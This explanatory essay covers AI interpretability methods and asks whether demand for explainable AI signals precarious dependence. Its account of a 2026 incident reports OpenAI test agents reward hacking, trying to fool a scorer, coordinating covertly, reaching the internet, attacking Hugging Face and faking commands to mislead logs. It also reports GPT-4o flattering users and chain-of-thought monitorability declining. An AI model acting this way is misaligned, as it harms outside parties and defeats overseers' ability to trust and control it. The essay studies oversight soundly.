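If the predictors were right 80% of the time without the explanation and 85% with it, the score would be 0.05/0.20, or 25%. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, scores ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped the predictors more than those of another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests language models have some information about themselves that an outside observer lacks.

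But between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that every predictor got the next case wrong. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a vehicle kill four men and steering it into four women. It let the men die and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it steered into the men.

These are forward simulation tests that use language models in place of people and ask yes/no questions about short descriptions. They show that self-explanations contain usable information about a model, but not that a doctor or loan officer would extract it. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that the same model can give different answers and explanations to the same question, so one run is weak evidence about the next. Asking for an explanation can also reduce a model's accuracy.

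### Monitoring through written reasoning

Developers also use chains of thought to monitor agents. A second program reads the text and flags signs of harmful behaviour. This can work even if the text is incomplete, as long as it reveals any harmful plans. Researchers call a model monitorable if an overseer can tell from its text, actions or activations whether it is about to do something harmful.

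According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI stated in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". Google DeepMind described its Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its predecessors but still found its reasoning legible. The trend matters even if no model hides anything on purpose, because less of a model's work appears in the text as it becomes able to do more without writing.

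Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) conclude in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent. They found that models which predict ordinary text better can also do more without written reasoning, and that some changes in network design also increase this ability. They acknowledge that the ability to work without written reasoning is an imperfect measure of monitorability.

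### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability can record every activation while a model runs, so they don't have to rely on what it writes. But a single unit often responds to several unrelated things, which makes a list of active units hard to interpret.

A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that re-describes a model's activations as a mixture of a few items from a long list. Researchers run the model on a large amount of text and record the N activations at one layer, which form a list of numbers x. The autoencoder turns x into a longer list f, in which most entries are zero, and then tries to rebuild x from f. In a simple version,

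f = max(0, Wx + b) and x̂ = Df + c

where training chooses the parameters W, b, D and c to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The second penalises every active entry, much as CORELS penalised every extra rule. Each entry of f is called a feature. To find out what a feature stands for, researchers read the passages that activate it most strongly and give it a label, such as "Texas" or "refusing a request". They can then test the label by steering, which means adding the feature's pattern to the model's activations and seeing whether the text changes to match the label.

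*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes cases where this worked. In one, researchers trained sparse autoencoders on computer code and used features for regular expressions (a notation for finding patterns in text) to improve a model's performance on tasks involving them.

Steering can work on one input and fail, or have side effects, on another. The features researchers find depend on the text they use, so two autoencoders for the same model can produce different lists. Kissane and colleagues identified a refusal feature from conversations between users and a model, but it did not carry over to ordinary web pages. A developer who used that feature to predict refusals would need to know in advance where it stopped working.

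### Tracing a circuit

A list of active features doesn't show how one leads to another. To trace those links, Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* builds a replacement model, a copy of the language model in which a more readable component, called a cross-layer transcoder, replaces the multi-layer perceptrons. These perceptrons are blocks of units that do much of the computing in each layer. The transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to reproduce what the perceptrons do to the activations, not just the activations themselves.

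The researchers then choose one prompt and one token that the model wrote. They calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the token, and discard the weak connections. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram whose arrows lead from the words of the prompt through features to the answer. Because the graph describes the replacement, the researchers still have to change the corresponding features in the original model and check whether its answer changes as the graph predicts.

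In 2025 Anthropic's researchers used the method on Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model answered Austin. In the graph, "Dallas" activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered Sacramento, which is strong evidence that it used Texas as an intermediate step. The graph also contained a weaker direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the two-step account is correct but incomplete.

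Another of their graphs shows why a model's explanation of how it got an answer needs checking. When asked for 36 + 59, the model computed the rough size of the sum along one route and its last digit along another. When asked how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1.

The researchers estimate that tracing gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published came from those successes. Each graph covers only one token of one answer. Tracing is a real advance on a printout of activations, but it leaves most prompts unexplained, even at the scale of a sentence.

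### Concepts a model is ready to put into words

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They looked for the concepts that a model could report at a given moment, whether or not it wrote them down. Their tool is called the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical term for a table of derivatives. It measures how a pattern of activations affects what the model eventually writes, averaged over many contexts, as Bownds (2026) explains in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*.

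Like a saliency map, the lens uses derivatives, but it connects a pattern inside the network with words, whereas a saliency map concerns the pixels of one image. The averaging is meant to capture what the pattern does in general. The researchers call the patterns the lens finds the J-space.

According to Anthropic's summary, reposted as *A global emergent workspace in language models (J-space)*, Claude can use a concept in the J-space for many purposes. Once "France" is active there, for example, Claude can name the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers blocked the J-space, Claude still conversed normally but lost its more advanced reasoning abilities. Fluency, correct grammar and recall of simple facts mostly didn't depend on the J-space.

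*Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) is a commentary by Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, the neuroscientists whose theory of human consciousness inspired the comparison with a workspace. They note that Anthropic's report was still changing during their discussions with Lindsey, partly in response to their questions. Their commentary is therefore informed criticism rather than an independent repetition of the experiments.

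The lens could be useful for oversight because it might reveal a concept the model is using but doesn't mention. That would help in the cases the hint experiments exposed, and it would matter more as models write down less of their reasoning. But knowing that "postcode" is active in the bank's agent wouldn't show whether the agent is using it to refuse the woman or to address the letter. Much of the model's processing also happens outside the J-space, where the lens produces no words.

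### Explanations of untrained networks

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and ran a standard analysis. Parts of the salmon's brain appeared to respond to the emotions in the photographs because the neuroscientists had tested many points without correcting for chance results. At the usual 5% threshold, about 50 of every 1,000 unrelated patterns should pass by chance.

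*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same problem. The researchers fed 300 sentences from film reviews to a version of BERT, an older language model, with random numbers in place of its trained parameters. They found "significant" correlations between its activations and whether a sentence was positive or negative. A probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from the activations, also did better than guessing, although the network had learned nothing.

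The paper cites similar results for more elaborate methods. Sparse autoencoders find interpretable-looking features in untrained language models, and some saliency maps failed Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation tests for a related reason. A random network scrambles its input without destroying it, so the structure of the text survives in the activations, where a flexible method can find it. A neat label on a feature is therefore poor evidence that the model learned the concept, and no evidence that the model uses it.

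One precaution is to run every analysis on a randomised copy of the network too, and trust only results that are clearly stronger in the trained one. The paper recommends this but considers it a minimal test. A more serious problem, according to the paper, is that several incompatible explanations may fit the same network equally well. If two routes through a network can each produce the answer, a researcher who blocks one of them sees no change and may wrongly conclude that it did nothing. Some studies of very small networks have found many conflicting circuits for the same behaviour.

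The Dallas result holds up fairly well against this criticism. The researchers predicted a specific wrong answer, Sacramento, and the model gave it, which a random network could not have done. But one successful intervention doesn't rule out other routes to the answer, and the model also has a direct connection from Dallas to Austin. The criticism is much stronger against labelled features that nobody has tested by intervening.

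### What interpretability is for

Some researchers have responded by lowering their aims. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders had done worse than simple probes at detecting harmful requests, and it made work on the autoencoders a lower priority. In December the team announced that it was also moving away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It would instead work on practical safety problems and judge methods by measurable results on specific tasks.

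This protects the team from fooling itself, because it can check whether a detector of harmful requests catches new ones without relying on an explanation of how the detector works. But a probe can work well without anyone knowing how the model uses the information the probe reads, and it may fail when users phrase their requests in a new way. The dispute is partly about whether reliable tools will come from understanding networks first or from solving one problem at a time, and neither side has a decisive result so far.

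Christopher Potts, a linguist and computer scientist at Stanford, had defended the more ambitious research that August in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025). He points out that neural networks are built by people, closed and deterministic, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists haven't given up trying to understand. He also lists improvements that came from analysing networks, from a better image classifier in 2013 to new designs for language models.

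The comparison with biology is encouraging about access, because researchers can rerun a network exactly and change any activation, which biologists cannot do with a brain. It is less convincing about design, because developers design the training but not the resulting circuits. Potts's examples of improved models are stronger, but most of them show that researchers could make networks perform better, not that anyone could predict what a finished model would do.

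In 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter its users excessively. People noticed this from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the standing instructions. Potts concedes that, as far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit in the model that produced the flattery, or was alerted by one. He says that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would invest heavily in adversarial testing now and in interpretability for the long term.

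Lee and colleagues want interpretability researchers to keep making claims about mechanisms, but to make them falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. In their example, a program translates "the doctor" into Spanish as *el doctor*, the masculine form, and a researcher finds a unit that controls this choice. If every doctor in the test sentences is a man, she can't tell whether the unit responds to doctors or to men. The program may be biased if the unit responds to doctors, but it is only using correct grammar if the unit responds to men. She can find out which by testing sentences about female doctors and male nurses, and her account should hold for those as well.

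By this standard, a label based on a feature's top twenty passages is weak until someone tests it on a different kind of text.

### What developers can predict, locate and change

Developers can predict some broad effects of their choices. Pachocki and colleagues, for instance, could relate a model's ability to work without written reasoning to how well it predicts text. Developers can also estimate from tests how often a model will succeed at similar tasks, but they can't inspect a new model's parameters and list what it will be able to do. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that as models become more capable, "understanding exactly what they can do gets harder" (Bensinger, 2026, *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*).

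Researchers can locate patterns for many concepts inside a network and can sometimes trace the route from a question to a short answer. An agent's work on a long task is much harder to trace. If explaining one of its decisions meant tracing five steps, each with an independent one-in-four chance of success, all five would succeed about one time in a thousand. The real figure could be higher, because the agent's text and its record of tool use would make some steps obvious. Even so, nobody has published a traced account of an agent's work over an hour.

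Developers are best at changing behaviour, though they mostly do it without knowing the mechanism. They typically notice a fault, adjust the training or the instructions, and test again, as OpenAI did when it corrected GPT-4o. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI recently adjusted what GPT-6.2 Astra will refuse after finding that the model had become easier to trick. Developers can't yet remove a tendency and show that it is gone in situations they haven't tested. Steering one feature can affect other behaviour, and blocking one route to a behaviour may leave another open.

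### What users understand

Almost none of this knowledge reaches the people who use the models. A clerk who works with the bank's agent every day may learn that it handles salaried applicants well but makes mistakes with seasonal workers. This may be more useful in practice than what a newly arrived researcher could offer. But she learns it by watching results, and a single update to the model could make it obsolete.

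She may not even have access to the full chain of thought. Davies and Bearman explain that developers have reason to withhold the raw text because competitors could train their own models on it and because it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. They recommend access only for qualified outsiders, such as accredited researchers. The raw text can also be hard to follow. When OpenAI published some of its agents' reasoning in a report on misaligned behaviour, it added plain-language interpretations.

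Schröppel tried to make a model's reasoning easier for users to check. His system divides a solution to a mathematical problem into self-contained steps, links each step to those it depends on, and lets the user correct a step without starting again. Participants rated this format more useful and easier to use than an ordinary chain of thought, and the model solved the problems about as well. But the experiments with heatmaps and pension advice showed that such ratings are a poor guide to understanding. A clear layout also can't make an unfaithful chain of thought faithful, although users can at least check that each mathematical step is valid.

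Most users read only the answer. Young searched both the chains of thought and the final answers for words that acknowledged a planted hint. Such words appeared in about 87.5% of the chains but only about 28.6% of the answers. A keyword count is crude, since a model can mention a hint without having relied on it. Still, if the bank's agent behaved the same way, the postcode might appear in its reasoning, where a developer with access could find it, but not in the letter to the woman who was refused.

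## Is the demand for explainable AI a sign of a precarious position?

The clerk who works with the bank's agent knows it mainly from watching its results, and the company that built it can explain only part of what it does. Customers, regulators and engineers keep asking for better explanations. Whether relying on poorly understood AI is precarious is a separate question from whether these requests are evidence that it is. The reliance could be dangerous even if people ask only because a statute entitles them to, and people in a safe position could still ask out of fear.

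### Dependence, surprise and fallback

People are in a precarious position if they depend heavily on something, it may fail in ways they can't foresee, and they have no ready fallback. All three conditions have to hold. A writer can't foresee every mistake a spelling corrector will make, but doesn't depend on it much. A hospital depends on electricity for nearly everything and can't foresee when the power will fail. But it can foresee what a power cut would do, so it keeps a generator.

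Not understanding an AI system mostly makes it harder for people to foresee what it will do. It can also leave them with less to fall back on if the system fails, because they can't easily repair something they don't understand. Their dependence on the system comes from how much work they have handed over to it, not from how well they understand it.

All three conditions can hold even for software that people wrote. *Intellectual Debt* (Zittrain, 2022) gives an example. In the summer of 2012, the Royal Bank of Scotland installed a routine update to its transaction-processing software. Millions of customers couldn't withdraw money or make payments, and one man spent a weekend in jail because he couldn't pay his bail. The problem lasted for days while the bank tried to work out what had gone wrong.

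### Intellectual debt

Engineers use the term "technical debt" for the cost of hasty changes that save money now but make a system harder to manage later. The earlier essay *Intellectual Debt* (Zittrain, 2019) describes a similar debt in science, which people take on when they accept answers that work without finding out why they work. For example, about a century passed between the discovery of aspirin and an explanation of how it works.

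Zittrain accepts some such borrowing. He would take a life-saving drug that nobody could explain, and he sees no need for a theory of why an AI-generated pizza recipe tastes good. He worries that machine learning extends this way of working from drug discovery to almost every field. Without a theory, it is hard to predict how a system will handle unusual cases, and nobody gets advance warning when the pattern it relies on stops holding.

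Suppose the bank's network was trained on records made while interest rates were low. A developer who knew the network relied on low rates would retrain it when rates rose. If he knew only that it had been accurate so far, he wouldn't discover the problem until borrowers stopped paying.

These debts can compound when systems interact. Zittrain describes two booksellers on Amazon who in 2011 were apparently using automatic rules to price the same book about flies. Every day one seller's price was 0.9983 times the other's, and the other seller then raised its price to 1.27059 times the first. Each round therefore multiplied the prices by

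0.9983 × 1.27059 ≈ 1.268

At that rate a price doubles about every three days, so it would rise from $100 to $1.7 million in about six weeks. The cheaper copy cost just over $1.7 million when a biologist noticed it.

Each rule fits on one line, and each seller could have explained its own. The example supports Zittrain's point about interaction, but it also shows that making every system explainable wouldn't be enough. Twenty systems form 190 pairs and more than a million groups of two or more, too many for anyone to test. Testing them may also be nobody's job, because this kind of debt can build up between systems that no one formally connected.

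Zittrain makes a good case that unexplained systems will surprise people. Whether a surprise does serious damage depends on the other two conditions. He accepts that some debts are worth having, and he proposes a collective balance sheet that records where people use answers they can't explain, so that researchers can investigate the highest-stakes cases first.

### Is this ignorance new?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a stronger claim in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, where he called people's lack of understanding of AI "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". He compared developing a generative model to growing a plant, because developers set only the conditions in which the model's behaviour develops. He argued that they therefore can't predict harmful behaviour well enough to rule it out, and that they discover ways of tricking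 a model only by trying them.

People have long relied on things they didn't understand. Brewers used yeast for thousands of years before anyone knew it was alive. Amodei himself lists economies and the development of the brain among the things people understand in principle but not in detail. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that people have rarely, if ever, built something that they couldn't explain and that also acts on its own and gains new abilities every few months.

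Amodei also openly acknowledges a commercial interest in the subject. Anthropic hopes interpretability will give it an advantage in industries where customers particularly value an explanation of decisions. He may therefore have written his essay about danger partly for commercial reasons, though this doesn't make his argument wrong.

In 2025 he could still write that nobody had seen solid evidence of models deceiving people or seeking power in truly real-world situations. He thought models' unexpected behaviour had not yet become a major concern. An incident the following year is a harder test of whether ignorance of AI is dangerous.

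### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit flaws in software. The agents running on these models were supposed to work separately, without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they instead left messages for one another in a shared internal service, got onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the agents responsible ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

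METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received impossible tasks. They soon found a way to produce the required answers without solving the tasks, but believed that an automatic scorer would read their records and disqualify them for cheating. They spent days trying to fool the scorer, which led to the attack. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI's scorer didn't make the check they feared.

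OpenAI's own account provides plenty of evidence that it lacked safeguards, whether or not it also lacked understanding. It already monitored many agents' chains of thought, but not in these tests. OpenAI says the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In later experiments, using the instructions and surrounding software from OpenAI's public products reduced the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by more than a hundredfold.

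These claims need some caution because OpenAI improved its monitors after the incident, when it already knew what they should look for, and METR had agreed not to assess the safeguards. A hundredfold reduction might also leave some agents willing to attack. Of the 700 that joined this attack, it would leave seven, though the real number could be higher or lower because the agents influenced one another.

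OpenAI also did not understand what its training had taught the model. Its technical report describes an agent that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent found a way to copy the original and was rewarded, which made similar behaviour more likely. When OpenAI reviewed the records after the incident, it found that such cheating had increased during training and that agents had increasingly shared information they were not supposed to. It also found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.

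Nobody needed to trace circuits inside the network to learn these things, because the agents often wrote plainly about what they were doing. One that refused to join the attack called it "clearly infrastructure hacking". Having a person or a program read the text would probably have helped much more than better feature attributions.

Nobody stopped the agents in time because safeguards were missing, and they were missing partly because of a lack of understanding. OpenAI had based its controls on what it knew about the threat at the time, and had concentrated its monitoring on agents that wrote code for its staff, not on research tests. A company can also protect itself against failures it doesn't fully understand, for example by keeping test systems off any network, but it first has to suspect that such failures are possible.

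The incident is a good example of an unforeseen failure, but not of a precarious dependence. Hugging Face didn't depend on OpenAI's agents. OpenAI's customers kept their service, and by 25 July the company had stopped all work with the model. A poorly understood system can harm people who have never used it, and those people need protection whether or not anyone depends on the system.

### What the investigators could reconstruct

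The investigation itself was in some ways more precarious. Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading and used about $400,000 of computing. METR reports that these agents overlooked a lot of data, invented differences between datasets and produced over a thousand pages of analysis that was often hard to follow.

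GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident. In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) estimates its share of the activity at roughly 5%. METR saw no specific case in which the model lied in its analysis, but couldn't rule it out. The investigators depended heavily on the model and didn't notice some of its errors for a long time, but a similar investigation without AI would have been completely infeasible in the time available.

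They did have ways to limit the damage. One was to take a random sample of 100 messages and look for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. From this they concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the message board. This showed that they had most of the evidence, but not that GPT-5.6 Sol had interpreted it correctly.

Some of the evidence was also false. In more than 7% of the transcripts, agents pretended to run one command while running another. METR found only small, obvious trials of this technique, but more ambitious falsification might leave no trace. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see, so the two reports may describe different records.

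METR used the messages and the agents' written reasoning to reconstruct the main events and many of the reasons the agents gave for joining the attack. It concluded that the agents had mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's account emphasises their search for ready-made solutions more, though it also describes their concern with the scorer. METR couldn't test either explanation by running the main model again under different conditions, because OpenAI had cut off access to it, even for its own researchers. METR didn't investigate how the behaviour had arisen in training, so the public has only OpenAI's account of that.

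### Medicines without known mechanisms

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that medicine provides a precedent for relying on opaque AI. His examples include aspirin and lithium, which stabilises mood, though psychiatrists still don't fully understand how. A plausible theory of how a treatment works can also turn out to be wrong. London therefore thinks careful evidence that a treatment works can matter more than an explanation of how. Ghassemi and colleagues made a similar case for validating medical AI.

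Testing can justify relying on a system because it can put an upper bound on how often we should expect failures. If a system has a probability p of making a serious mistake in each case, the chance of seeing no mistake in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 5% when p is about 3/n. So if the bank's network makes no serious mistake in 3,000 test cases, its developer can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000. With a million applicants a year, the network could still make up to 1,000 serious mistakes annually. But the bank can decide whether it can bear that many, and prepare to correct them, without knowing how the network works.

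The calculation assumes that future cases will resemble the test cases. This assumption is usually safer for a drug than for a general agent, because every tablet contains the same compound and doctors prescribe it for a limited set of conditions. An agent chooses its own actions, and a company may later change the agent's model, tools or instructions. OpenAI's experiments with different instructions and surrounding software suggest how much these changes can matter.

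The agents were also more likely to join the message board when they could spend longer reasoning about a task, so a test that gave them less time would have underestimated the danger. Testing one agent at a time could also have missed it, because agents drew others into the attack. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another posted "GO".

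Drugs have similar problems on a smaller scale. Zittrain points out that people often discover harmful interactions between drugs only after the drugs reach the market, and that this is one reason doctors adopt new drugs and later abandon them. The risk to patients is usually acceptable because regulators require trials, doctors report harm, and another treatment is often available. The comparison with medicine therefore supports relying on something opaque if people test it thoroughly, monitor it in use and can stop using it. The bank's loan network could meet those conditions, but they would be much harder to meet for an agent that can use the internet and work with hundreds of others.

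### Human decision-makers

People are opaque too. The philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that many critics apply a double standard by expecting algorithms to be more transparent than human decision-makers can be. In *The Opaque Nature of Intelligence and the Pursuit of Explainable AI*, Thomson, van Stein and colleagues review some of the psychological evidence. People often make up reasons for a decision afterwards. Asking them to think aloud captures only part of their reasoning, and recordings of brain activity give a fragmented picture. Thomson and colleagues suggest that opacity may be intrinsic to intelligent decision-making, and question whether people need explanations to trust complex systems.

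A loan officer might sincerely tell the woman he refused that the reason was a missed payment, when her accent actually influenced him. Banks relied on officers like him for generations, which is a good answer to anyone who demands a fuller explanation from a network than any person could give.

But it doesn't settle whether reliance on the network is precarious, because a large bank rarely depends on one officer. Suppose any decision-maker has a 1% chance of having a disastrous blind spot, such as approving every application from a company that doesn't exist. If the bank has 50 officers and their blind spots are independent, the chance that all of them have this one is negligible, and the others can keep working while the bank replaces anyone who does. If one model makes all the decisions, there is a 1% chance that every branch has the problem. The average error is the same in both cases,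 but the bank with one model has no other decision-makers to keep working while it replaces the model.

The contrast is less stark in reality than in the example. Real officers share training and prejudices, so their mistakes aren't independent. Copies of a model don't always behave identically, and some of OpenAI's agents read the message board and refused to take part. Still, an institution that replaces many people with one model should expect more of its failures to happen together, even if the model is better than any of them on average.

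### How much the demand tells us

Even if relying on a particular system is precarious, the demand for explanations isn't necessarily good evidence of it. Evidence supports a claim only to the extent that we would expect to see it more if the claim were true than if it were false. Bayes's rule is a formula for calculating how much the evidence should change our belief in the claim.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that we start with a 50% belief that reliance on a system is precarious. People demand explanations in 90% of precarious cases and 60% of safe ones. After we learn that people demand explanations of this system, the probability becomes

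P(precarious | demand) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.6

Out of 100 systems, 50 would be precarious and 50 safe. 45 of the precarious systems and 30 of the safe ones would attract the demand, so 45 of the 75 systems that attract it, or 60%, would be precarious. Seeing the demand would therefore raise the probability that a system is precarious by only ten percentage points, even though 90% of precarious systems attract it.

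Hearing the same demand from many organisations may add little evidence. If we treated requests for explanations from ten organisations as independent, the probability would rise to about 98%. But if all ten were responding to the same new law, their requests would amount to a single piece of evidence.

The result depends heavily on how often people ask for explanations of safe systems, and they might do so for many reasons. Lenders have legal duties to give reasons, companies want to reassure customers, and developers want to find faults. Scientists may be curious about what a model has found in their data. Physicians wanted explanations from MYCIN, whose rules they could read. Amodei mentions several of these motives, and adds that interpretability might help people judge whether an AI system is sentient.

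The demand for explanations can also keep people from becoming dependent on AI. Amodei says that opacity keeps AI out of many financial and safety-critical uses, and that in mortgage lending a legal requirement for explainable decisions can block it altogether. In such cases people are asking for explanations of a system they don't yet rely on. If a bank keeps its loan officers because a regulator insists on explanations, it can still make lending decisions without AI.

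Zittrain and Amodei both argue from what the systems are like, and neither infers that people are in a precarious position from the fact that they ask for explanations. The technology writer David Weinberger comes closest to discussing this inference, and he warns against a version of it. In *A Plea for Inexplicability* (2023), he says the urgency of the demand may lead people to what he calls the easy but dangerously false conclusion that inexplicability is a failure.

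He thinks the demand comes partly from a long Western tradition of treating explanation as a means of control and as proof that people are entitled to control the world. In his view, machine learning often works because it captures patterns too complicated for people to explain, so a model may be opaque because the world is. He supports research on interpretability but doesn't think it will ever explain everything.

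If Weinberger is right, the demand has a cultural cause that would exist even if every AI system were safe. But his argument can't show that relying on them is safe. Farmers have always depended on weather they couldn't fully explain, and a farmer with no stored grain was in a precarious position even if nobody was to blame for failing to explain a drought. Weinberger also starts from the fact that the models work, but people may not know whether a general agent will keep working in situations they haven't tested.

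Some demands for explainable AI are better evidence of a precarious position than others. Suppose the people who run a system ask for explanations, saying they can't explain a recent failure and can't do without the system. If demands of this kind arose in 30% of precarious cases and 5% of safe ones, hearing one would raise a 50% belief that the position is precarious to about 86%. Such a demand is stronger evidence because the people making it report that they depend on the system and have no fallback.

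Failures in 2026 prompted METR to ask companies to record incidents in which agents misbehave and to investigate the most serious ones in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR wants to know what motives lay behind the behaviour and how training and deployment produced them. This request is more closely connected with danger than a customer's request for a letter explaining a loan decision. But anyone who already knows about the incidents learns little more about the danger from METR's request.

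### When people stop asking

Dependence can also become dangerous while hardly anyone asks for explanations. The Royal Bank of Scotland's customers had little reason to ask how its transaction software worked until it stopped. Zittrain worries that people will build machine learning into larger systems and then forget about it, as builders did with asbestos. Horvitz and West fear that people may gradually lose interest in understanding AI.

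OpenAI's staff had several opportunities to ask more questions before the attack. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and the staff who investigated linked the activity to a test whose agents were using an improvised message board. OpenAI says the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. The leaders who handled a related security incident in early July didn't know about the message board or its significance.

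Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI discovered its own role only after Hugging Face publicly reported the attack. The programmer Simon Willison notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned they had already been revoked. Public calls for an explanation came after the damage, and questions inside OpenAI in June would have been far more useful.

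If people in precarious positions often stop asking for explanations, a demand for them can be evidence that the position is safe. Suppose people demand explanations in 40% of precarious cases and still in 60% of safe ones. A demand would then lower a 50% belief that the position is precarious to 40%, while silence would raise it to 60%. With the original numbers, silence would have lowered the same belief to 20%. Nobody has measured how often either kind of case leads to a demand, so we can't be sure whether a demand should raise or lower our belief.

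### Better indicators

Measuring the three conditions directly would be more useful. To measure dependence, the bank could list every decision that relies on the agent and estimate what would happen if the agent were unavailable for an hour, a day or a month. It should also find out which of its suppliers and competitors use the same model, because a lender it plans to send applicants to during a breakdown may have the same breakdown. Zittrain's balance sheet could provide much of this information for a whole industry, if companies agreed to contribute.

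To measure foresight, the bank's developers could write down before each update how they expect the agent to fail and how often, then compare these predictions with what happened. The most useful figure would be the share of serious failures of a kind nobody had listed. A falling number of failures isn't enough to show foresight, because an agent may fail rarely but always in ways its developers didn't predict.

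The delay between the first sign of a problem and its recognition is also informative. At OpenAI, about eight weeks passed between the observations in late May and 20 July, when the company connected its agents with the attack. After a severe alert, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. Planted faults could show whether they do. Some of these faults should be unknown to the monitors' designers, because a monitor may work well only on the last incident.

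The bank can measure its fallback by switching the agent off for a day every few months, without warning the loan officers, and recording how many applications they decide, how many of those decisions hold up on review, and how long it takes to restore normal service. An annual test with the same two experienced officers wouldn't be enough, because one of them may retire. If the rest of the staff could handle most of the work, the bank could survive an unpredicted failure. If they could handle only a tenth, the bank would need to train more of them or give the agent less to do, even if no customer had ever asked how the agent worked.
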